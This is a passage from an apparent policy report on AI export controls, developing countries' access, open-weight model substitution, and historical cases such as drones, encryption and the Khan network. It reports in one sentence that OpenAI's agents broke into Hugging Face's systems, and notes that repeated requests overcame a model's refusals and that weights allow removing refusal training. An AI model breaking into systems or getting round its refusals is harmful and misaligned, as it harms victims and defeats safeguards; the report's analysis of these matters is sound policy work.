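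Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that the November rule could affect the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres it hopes to attract through Redata, a package of incentives. The supercomputer is meant to reduce Brazil's dependence on other countries, but Brazil may now need US permission to import the chips for it.

Governments began most of these programmes because they wanted jobs, better public services and models that worked well in their languages. India's cabinet approved its national AI programme in March 2024, ten months before the United States announced quotas for most of the world, and the Brazilian plans were under way before the November rule. The June shutdown and the chip rules have given these governments a stronger argument for funding they were already seeking.

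### Contesting the rules in international bodies

Developing countries have a good economic reason to object to a divided AI market. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate how welfare changes as the world splits into blocs. In the model, countries that lag in AI lose more than the leaders, and poor households lose 40% to 80% more than the richest tenth. Each further step towards separation also causes a larger loss than the one before.

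These results depend on assumptions about how economies will use AI. The most influential is how easily AI can replace human labour. If it is 10% easier than the model assumes, the estimated losses rise by about 8.5%. The general pattern held when the researchers changed their assumptions, but the size of the losses varied a lot. The simulation models broad fragmentation, so it can't be used to estimate what a particular chip rule will cost Kenya.

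The BRICS group discussed AI at its September 2026 summit in New Delhi. Its members include Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, but also Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* quotes their declaration, which called AI an "immense opportunity" and said international cooperation on access to it was essential, especially for the Global South. The declaration also mentioned safety and reducing risks. The quoted passage does not name the United States or export controls, and the summit took place two months before the November rule.

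At the closing session the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said China would help set up a BRICS open-source AI community, support cooperation on language models and provide training courses. Members could use this help whatever happened to American policy. It would also benefit China by giving Chinese companies more foreign users.

An editorial in the Hindustan Times, which does not speak for the Indian government, found the offer compelling but objected to the terms. It argued that Chinese law requires models to align with the state's objectives and that a project led by Beijing could not be free of this influence. It preferred a framework proposed by India and France, which combines open infrastructure with democratic values and privacy. The objection about values is fair, because a downloaded model keeps tendencies from its training until someone changes them. The worry about data is weaker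 if an Indian hospital runs the model on its own computers, because no patient records need to go to China.

BRICS is poorly suited to campaign against American export controls. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have negotiated their own access to American chips and would risk that access by leading a protest. China has its own export controls on rare earths. Ethiopia probably has more to gain than either Gulf state from rules that apply to all countries, but it has much less influence in the group.

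In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by the United States, that encouraged countries to help developing nations benefit from AI. That July it adopted one proposed by China on building AI capacity, which called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Both passed without a vote. Developing countries can cite the second when they criticise export controls, but neither resolution is binding or requires anyone to sell chips. The Assembly has since created an annual dialogue on AI governance, which has no power over export licences.

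Developing countries could in theory go further by bringing a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China challenged the American chip controls there in December 2022, and the United States answered that WTO judges should not review national security decisions. Even a country that won could be left waiting, because the losing side can appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear appeals since 2019.

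The day after the November rule was announced, Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that Brazil was considering whether to contest it or negotiate. Officials had not decided, and they recognised how much control the United States had over the supply of chips. ABES favours negotiation. The easiest step for any of the five countries is to send BIS a formal comment before 19 January 2027. Brazil could use its comment to ask for a small-order exception for universities, which would be hard to portray as a favour to China.

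## Whether restriction moves buyers to less controlled supply

Opponents of strict export controls often argue that a refused buyer will go to a less controlled source, meaning one with weaker safeguards or oversight, such as a smuggler or a freely downloadable model. If enough buyers do this, the restriction makes the world more dangerous. People have made the same argument about encryption, satellites and drones, where the record is longer. It depends on five claims:

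1. Buyers still want the capability after a refusal.
2. They can get it from another source.
3. That source is good enough for their purpose.
4. It has weaker safeguards than the source they lost.
5. Switching causes more harm than the restriction prevents.

A restriction may reduce harm even when buyers can easily find a less safe source, because some will give up instead of switching. Whether it does depends on how many switch and how much more harm they do afterwards.

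### How much switching makes a restriction backfire

Suppose, for illustration, that each use of a closed, monitored model does one unit of harm on average, and the same use of a downloadable model does three because nobody filters requests or closes accounts. A government blocks 100 uses of the closed model, which prevents 100 units of harm. If 20 of those uses move to the downloadable model, they do 60 units of harm, so the restriction still reduces total harm. If 50 move, they do 150 units, so the restriction increases total harm.

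A restriction reduces harm only while *s* × *r* is less than 1, where *s* is the share of blocked uses that switch to less controlled supply and *r* is the harm of a switched use divided by the harm of a controlled one. If a switched use does three times as much harm, the break-even point is one third of blocked uses switching.

A weaker or later alternative does less damage. If harm falls in proportion to capability and the downloadable model is 60% as capable, *r* drops from 3 to 1.8. If the model is equally capable but arrives six months into a two-year period, switchers can use it for only three-quarters of the time, and *r* drops from 3 to 2.25.

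The restriction is harder to justify if it also causes people to lose benefits. Suppose each use also provides 0.4 units of benefit, which people lose if they stop but keep if they switch. The restriction is then worthwhile only if 1 − 3*s* − 0.4(1 − *s*) is above zero, which means the share who switch, *s*, must be below about 23%.

| Assumptions | Harm per switched use | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
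| Basic case | 3 | 33% |
| Alternative is 60% as capable | 1.8 | 56% |
| Alternative arrives six months late | 2.25 | 44% |
| Weaker and late | 1.35 | 74% |
| Basic case, counting lost benefits | 3 | 23% |
| Weaker and late, counting lost benefits | 1.35 | 51% |

The last row assumes that a weaker, later model also does proportionately less good. If the average use does more good than harm, as it probably does in a school or clinic, blocking it is a mistake even if no buyer switches to a less controlled supplier.

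The effect of a restriction also depends on who switches. For example, a restriction might block 1,000 users, of whom ten are attackers who each did one unit of harm and the rest are harmless. If 200 of the harmless users and eight of the attackers move to the downloadable model, and each attacker does three units of harm there, only about 21% of users have switched but total harm has risen from 10 units to 24. An attacker has a strong reason to look for another model, whereas a teacher may just go back to doing the work by hand. Figures for overall use can therefore make a restriction look more successful than it is.

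### Demand for the blocked product and who else supplies it

Buyers clearly still want advanced chips after being refused them, since people have risked prison to smuggle them. There is much less evidence about models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, their users could still use the company's older models or OpenAI's, which the suppliers also monitored. Users who did so lost some capability but did not move to a less controlled source.

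The main suppliers of downloadable models are Chinese. The AI policy researcher Graham Webster writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Chinese laboratories provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. American companies publish some too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4.

Many developers use the Chinese models. In July 2026 the National Law Review put their share at roughly 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to a choice of models. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, about 40% of new derivative models (modified versions of existing ones) were based on Qwen. Even some national projects depend on Qwen, including the UAE's K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION.

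These shares don't show how much people in developing countries use Chinese models, because they don't include users' locations. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and most ChatGPT users never use it. Download counts don't measure the number of users either, because a company's servers may download the same file many times, or a company may download a model and never run it.

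The shares also can't show that export controls caused the uptake. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and for most of that time people in most countries could use American models online without a licence.

Price is probably a bigger reason than restriction for buyers to move to less controlled models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared costs using the developers' advertised prices. One long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

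A better test would compare countries that lost access to an American model with similar countries that kept it. The June shutdown can't provide that comparison, because Anthropic cut off every country at once.

### How far open models lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind on average, or eight points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months.

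The gap looks wider for hacking. UK AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times through a simulated corporate network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it, though UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate based on a cyber version of its index.

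| Published | Measured by | What it covers | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear from these estimates whether the gap is closing. UK AISI thinks it is, because its internal tests in 2025 found a longer lag of 6 to 10 months, but Epoch's general estimate of the lag rose slightly. UK AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

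The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests.

The most detailed public comparison concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. British and American government testers published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, before Moonshot had published the weights. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

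One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

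Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so that ability is no longer limited to a few closed models. But the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would probably be harder to break into. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

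For someone without approved access, the practical gap is smaller than these results suggest, because the American models ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. An attacker might well get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that keeps refusing.

Whether an open model is good enough depends on the job. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Either would probably be good enough for a ministry that needs software written or letters translated.

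Some attacks don't need the best model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the model could study each fix to find the flaw. This is much easier than finding an unknown flaw, but the resulting attack can do the victim just as much harm.

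### Whether the alternatives have weaker safeguards

The evidence is fairly strong that the models restricted buyers could turn to are less controlled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, even when testers used Moonshot's hosted version. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights can often undo its refusal training.

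Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That finding doesn't show that export controls drove the hackers to DeepSeek, since a cheap model without supervision would attract them anyway.

Chinese developers have started to respond. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights. Removing a skill probably lasts longer than teaching the model to refuse, although a determined user could try to train the skill back in.

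Less supervision can be an advantage for an honest user, such as a hospital that wants to keep its patient records private. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Assuming that a use becomes three times as harmful when it moves to less controlled supply may therefore greatly understate the harm from a ransomware gang and be plainly wrong for the hospital.

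### Smuggled and rented chips

Unlike AI models, which can be downloaded, smuggled chips have to be physically moved across a border. Anews describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines to hide the shipment of the real servers to China. Indictments contain accusations rather than established facts, and they cover only schemes that investigators have found.

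The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia's processors, which denies diverting any to China. The US government has blacklisted the company, but blacklisting requires much less proof than a criminal conviction.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that it is hard to say whether smuggling is a minor or a major source of supply.

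Trade records can't narrow the range much. Singapore accounts for a large share of Nvidia's recorded sales, but its government says most of those chips never enter the country. A multinational can pay the bill in Singapore and have the chips sent to a data centre elsewhere. That would explain Singapore's share, although it doesn't rule out that some of the chips later went on to China.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, and may have got more computing power by renting than from smugglers. The industry's estimate of how much Malaysian data-centre capacity served the Chinese market supports this, though it presumably includes ordinary servers as well as advanced chips.

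Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, because a data centre's operator has to follow American rules if it wants more chips. American inspectors cannot reach a smuggled server in China. If the November 2026 rule pushes Chinese customers from renting to smuggling, the US government will see less of what they do. Supporters of the rule can answer that most customers would fail to replace what they lost, because smuggling 10,000 chips takes a large criminal operation rather than a rental contract.

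The same rule leaves poor countries under arms embargoes a lawful and well-controlled alternative to buying advanced chips. A university in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that can't buy them can rent a few from a data centre abroad, provided it is not the main user. Lack of money and a poor internet connection are more likely obstacles than the rule.

### The value of added cost and delay

Defenders of export controls can accept some smuggling, because it gets buyers fewer working chips for the same money. A smuggler has to pay for dummy servers and middlemen, and can't rely on the manufacturer for repairs.

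Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the largest known Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, is 25 times as high. Export controls are probably one reason for the difference, along with the limits of China's own chip industry.

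But Chinese models are only months behind, so a chip shortage has held back their abilities much less than their training runs. Chip controls do not stop researchers from copying published methods or from training a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation.

The argument that restriction adds cost is therefore much stronger for chips than for models, because many open models cost less to use than the American ones they replace. For models, the remaining benefit is delay. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In the illustrative calculation, shortening the delay from six months to four lowers the break-even share only from 44% to 40%, so a difference of a couple of months has little effect on the result.

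Delay also helps only if defenders use the time. A clinic that updates its computers once a year may get nothing from a four-month head start, and Epoch's Firefox result suggests that published fixes could even help attackers break in. Help with installing patches would probably benefit many developing countries more than another month of delay.

### Whether the alternative will last

A buyer who switches to Chinese models depends on China continuing to publish them. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. President Xi Jinping called for open-source cooperation the same month, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that he also demanded security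 and control in the same speech.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety.

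The draft is ambiguous, and some reports link the conditions to whether the developer trained the model on data that China considers important to national security. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10^26 operations, the same threshold the United States used in its 2025 control on weights. Only four, including Kimi K3, have more than two trillion parameters. The top-ten condition could apply to many more models, because ranking organisations use different tests.

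Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a few technologies that would face a total ban: tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China calls "core data".

The Chinese government says it does not want to end open release. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson promising automatic licences for open-source development. An interim rule already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). As of 3 December, the controls were still a proposal, according to Herbert Smith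 Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. That seems right, because an automatic licence places little burden on a developer today, but a government that issues licences can later stop issuing them. Alibaba has already released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, though it may have done so for commercial reasons, as it apparently did with an earlier model.

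The Chinese draft would restrict sending weights abroad or installing a covered model on foreign servers, but foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and APIs. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that Chinese companies could get automatic licences to run models on servers they own abroad. Over time, this could move foreign users from downloaded copies to services that Chinese companies monitor. Criminals would find those services less attractive, which weakens the substitution argument. But a Kenyan hospital that switched from an American service to a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign supplier that could cut off its access.

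Existing users would keep the copies they had downloaded but miss later improvements. Shivam warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek and Qwen could face uncertainty over future releases and commercial use.

The US government could also restrict the use of Chinese AI. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology into the United States, and The Straits Times' October report lists possible US sanctions among the Chinese industry's worries. The National Law Review warns that companies subject to US export law can already break it by using a Chinese model in certain ways. For example, they could send controlled technical data to a service in China.

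An American ban on Chinese models could affect foreigners who use them through American companies. Z.ai, for example, offers its GLM models on Amazon's cloud, and a Ghanaian start-up that uses them there could lose access if Amazon had to remove them. A ban would be much harder to enforce against a start-up running its own copy. But the UAE had to remove Huawei equipment to get American chips, and Washington could make a similar demand about Chinese models the next time a country needs a licence for those chips.

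## What earlier controls on weapons-related technology did to supply

Governments restricted exports of technology with military uses long before AI. Five earlier cases involved armed drones, commercial satellites, encryption, satellite navigation and nuclear equipment. In all five, substitutes appeared after buyers were refused, but some took days and others almost two decades, and not all of them were less controlled. These cases probably make substitution look more common than it is, because buyers who give up seldom become well-known examples.

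### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a supplier club, an informal group of exporting states that agree on common rules. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members, which apply the rules through their own laws.

The Missile Technology Control Regime divides exports into two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I includes complete drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply a strong presumption of denial to these drones, whatever their intended use, and may approve sales only on "rare occasions". Members may not export factories for making these drones. Category II includes drones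 that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, and members have more freedom to approve those.

In 1987 most drones flew one way, often as targets for testing missiles, so it made sense to treat them like missiles. Later American models such as the Predator and the Reaper returned after a mission, but they still fell under Category I.

China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, and it says its export models fall just below the Category I limit. The National Interest, citing figures from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, reported that China exported 10 armed drones to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18. The United States sold five over the same ten years, all to Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sells arms to more countries*.

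Some of China's customers had tried to buy American drones first. The South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market* reports that Iraq bought at least four Chinese drones in 2015 after failing to complete a deal for Predators, and that the UAE bought two Chinese models after a similar failure.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, count 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019, compared with three before then. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies, according to Majalla's reprint of the essay. In a peer-reviewed study, *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), the same researchers found that before 2011 a country's form of government made no significant difference to whether it obtained armed drones. After that, non-democracies became significantly more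 likely to obtain them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market.

Turkey then overtook China. It had started its own drone industry after being unable to import American models, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. These figures exclude other exporters such as Israel and Iran, and they count deals, whereas SIPRI's count aircraft.

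A government at war can now choose among several sellers. In 2021–25 Sudan's army received armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft from at least five countries, including Turkey, Iran and the UAE (George, Djokic and colleagues, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, 2026).

The substitutes came with fewer controls. The United States required buyers to follow international humanitarian law and could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they did not. China imposed no such restrictions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), and War on the Rocks describes Turkey's export conditions as lax. Chinese-made drones like those the UAE bought also appear to have reached the forces of the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar, in breach of an arms embargo, according to *United Arab Emirates*, a profile by the British think tank RUSI.

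The Chinese drones were not always reliable. Iraq used them in more than 260 strikes against Islamic State, but by 2019 only one of its CH-4B drones was reportedly fit for missions, according to Middle East Eye's *Will US drone sales to the UAE clip Chinese wings*. Jordan tried to sell its CH-4Bs the same year.

It is hard to say how much of this the MTCR caused. Turkey is a member, but its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I limit. An American company could have built a drone that small for export without facing the presumption of denial. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2023) describes Turkish armed drones as cheap and high-performing, so some buyers would probably have chosen them even without the controls.

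The best test came in July 2020, when the Trump administration began treating certain drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This lifted the strong presumption against exporting the Reaper, and the Biden administration kept the policy. But CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years. Either the United States had other reasons for caution, or cheaper rivals had already taken the market.

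In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, as it does exports of fighter aircraft. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, according to a Reuters report cited in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Saudi Arabia had reportedly bought Chinese drones by 2016, when it could not get American ones, so a buyer that switches suppliers may still return.

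People disagree about whether to loosen the rules further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for more radical reform and argues that supplying chosen partners with American missiles and drones is part of the solution. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could make it easier to justify one for missiles.

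The MTCR has a better record with missiles, its main target. In the 1980s Argentina was developing a ballistic missile, the Condor II, with help from Egypt, Iraq and European companies. Western governments tightened controls on the technology, money ran short, and Argentina gave up the project in the early 1990s under American pressure. Few companies could supply the parts, and most of them were in MTCR countries.

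### Commercial satellites

In 1996 the US government moved commercial satellites from the State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's looser export rules. That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, and American companies allegedly helped China work out why. Congress feared that such advice could improve Chinese missiles, so it put satellites back under ITAR from 1999. American manufacturers then needed the State Department's approval even to discuss technical performance with customers in friendly countries.

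European satellite makers already had competing products. In 2003 the Arab satellite operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared licensing delays. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Canada's Telesat also turned to Astrium because it was tired of the paperwork. China developed its own DFH-4 satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

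The French company Alcatel began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, one with no parts covered by the American arms rules. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005, about six years after the rules changed.

Estimates of the damage to American companies vary widely. The Space Review puts their average market share at 83% before the change and 50% afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* gives 45% for 2000, a fall of 30 percentage points. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) cites 63% for 1996–98 and 41% for 2002–05. It also reports that the American share had risen to 69% by 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR, a figure that critics of the rules usually leave out.

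Hoffner also points out that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order. Many satellites launched in 2000 and 2001 were ordered before the rules changed, so ITAR can't explain much of any early fall in revenue. The dot-com crash then hit American telecommunications companies especially hard. The late 1990s were also an unusually strong period to compare later years against, because the American company Iridium launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999.

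The ITAR-free satellite was also a weaker rival than it looked. US investigators found that the best-selling model contained American parts whose makers had not obtained licences. By 2013 its manufacturer had dropped the whole line.

American companies lost some orders. In one survey they blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, but this was only about 1% of US space revenue, and the companies had an interest in looser rules. Buyers could turn to European satellites, which were free of the restriction that mattered most to Congress because they could fly on Chinese rockets. Nobody seems to have established how much the controls slowed China's own space industry, which a sound defence of them would need to show. The US government moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules in 2014 but continued to forbid sales to China.

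### Encryption and satellite navigation

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. For much of the decade, companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used weak keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million a second could try them all in 13 days, and 100 such computers would need about three hours. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many values, so no one could realistically try them all.

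People abroad could get American encryption software without waiting for a foreign company to build a substitute. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies quickly left the country. Nobody could withdraw those copies or see who was using them. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, supporters later published the program's code as a book, which people abroad could scan and turn back into software.

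Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the encryption controls failed, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. The controls clearly failed against anyone determined to hide something. But most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and for several years that was often the weak export version. The controls therefore probably helped American intelligence agencies read some foreign messages.

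The controls also weakened security at home. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using weak export-grade encryption, which many websites' software still supported 15 years after the limits ended.

The possibility of losing access to GPS was enough to encourage substitutes. The United States provided the signal for free, but until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian version less accurate. It also kept the ability to deny service in a crisis, which American allies had little reason to expect but could not rule out. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that these policies drove Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

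European governments built Galileo partly because they feared being denied access to GPS, but they also wanted jobs, a stronger space industry and a system under civilian control. They approved Galileo's development in 2002, two years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, and its first services began in 2016.

The EU and the United States agreed in 2004 to make the civilian signals of Galileo and GPS work together, and a modern phone can combine several systems, which benefits users everywhere. Galileo is thus not a worrying example of a less controlled substitute. BeiDou is a bigger problem for Washington because it can guide Chinese weapons whether or not GPS is available.

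### Nuclear equipment and the Khan network

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules in 1978. Members sell listed nuclear equipment only if the buyer accepts international inspections. They are supposed to be especially cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because either can produce material for a bomb. Many developing countries objected that the rules undercut the access to peaceful technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

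Pakistan got around the controls with stolen designs. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He stole designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan then bought many of the parts separately from European companies, because the early control lists covered complete equipment much better than components. By the early 1980s it could enrich uranium.

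Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of dealers and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts from the network's workshop in Malaysia. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

The network was less controlled than the suppliers it replaced, since it also sold Libya drawings for a nuclear weapon. But it was not a very good substitute. Iran received its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor-fuel level until 2006, partly because it had suspended the work under a diplomatic deal. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges but never had a working enrichment plant. It had plenty of oil money but too few engineers, and it could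 not ask the original manufacturer for help.

The strongest evidence for supplier controls comes from cancelled sales. In the 1970s France agreed to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but American pressure ended both deals. South Korea gave up its weapons effort, while Pakistan had to rely on centrifuges and finish its plutonium work later without the French plant.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though many others have the money and engineers to build them. Export controls are only part of the reason. Most countries have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, some rely on American protection, and many never wanted a bomb. Still, the Khan network shows how hard it could be to get a bomb, even for a government with stolen designs and a willing smuggler.

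### What makes substitution likely

| Technology | Copying or building a substitute | Who supplied it | Time | Less controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Almost free to copy | Anyone with the software | Days | Yes |
| Commercial satellites | Expensive factories and skilled staff | European companies, then China | Up to six years | In part |
| Armed drones | An aircraft industry, but cheap models exist | China, then Turkey | About a decade | Yes |
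| Satellite navigation | Billions of dollars | Europe, Russia, China | 14 years for Galileo | Not in Europe's case |
| Uranium enrichment | Hard even with the designs | The Khan network | Up to 19 years, or never | Yes |

The times are only roughly comparable. The decade for drones runs from the first American strikes in the early 2000s to China's large sales after 2013, while the figure for satellites starts from the change in the law.

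How easily a technology can be copied matters most. Once the encryption program PGP was public, each new user needed only a computer, whereas each new customer of the Khan nuclear smuggling network had to assemble and run thousands of delicate centrifuges. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to encryption for this reason, although large models still need expensive hardware to run.

**The number of producers** determines how well a supplier club can work. One large exporter outside the MTCR was enough to give Iraq and the UAE another source of armed drones. European satellite makers already existed in 1999, so customers could switch as soon as they needed their next satellite. Argentina's missile project, by contrast, depended on companies whose governments were willing to stop them. A club also has to agree on what it covers. Turkey, an MTCR member, built a large export business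 with drones far too small to reach the MTCR's limit.

**The buyer's resources** include skills as well as money. Turkey had engineers who could develop a drone, and the European Union could pay for its own navigation satellites. Most developing countries have to wait until someone else builds a substitute and sells it cheaply. ProPublica reports that Ethiopia, which had a small fleet of ageing Soviet-era jets, turned to Turkish TB2 drones during the Tigray war. Poor countries therefore tend to get substitutes later than rich ones, but can get them very quickly once a cheap exporter appears.

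How long a restriction can delay a country depends on how long it takes to build a substitute. A delay of 19 years leaves time for inspections, diplomacy or a change of government, but almost nothing can be done in a few days. A restriction that lasts for years also gives other countries time and a reason to build their own industries. Turkey now exports armed drones to countries that never asked the United States for one, so lifting the American restriction can't undo its effects on supply.

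## Consent rules and export bans for hazardous waste and chemicals

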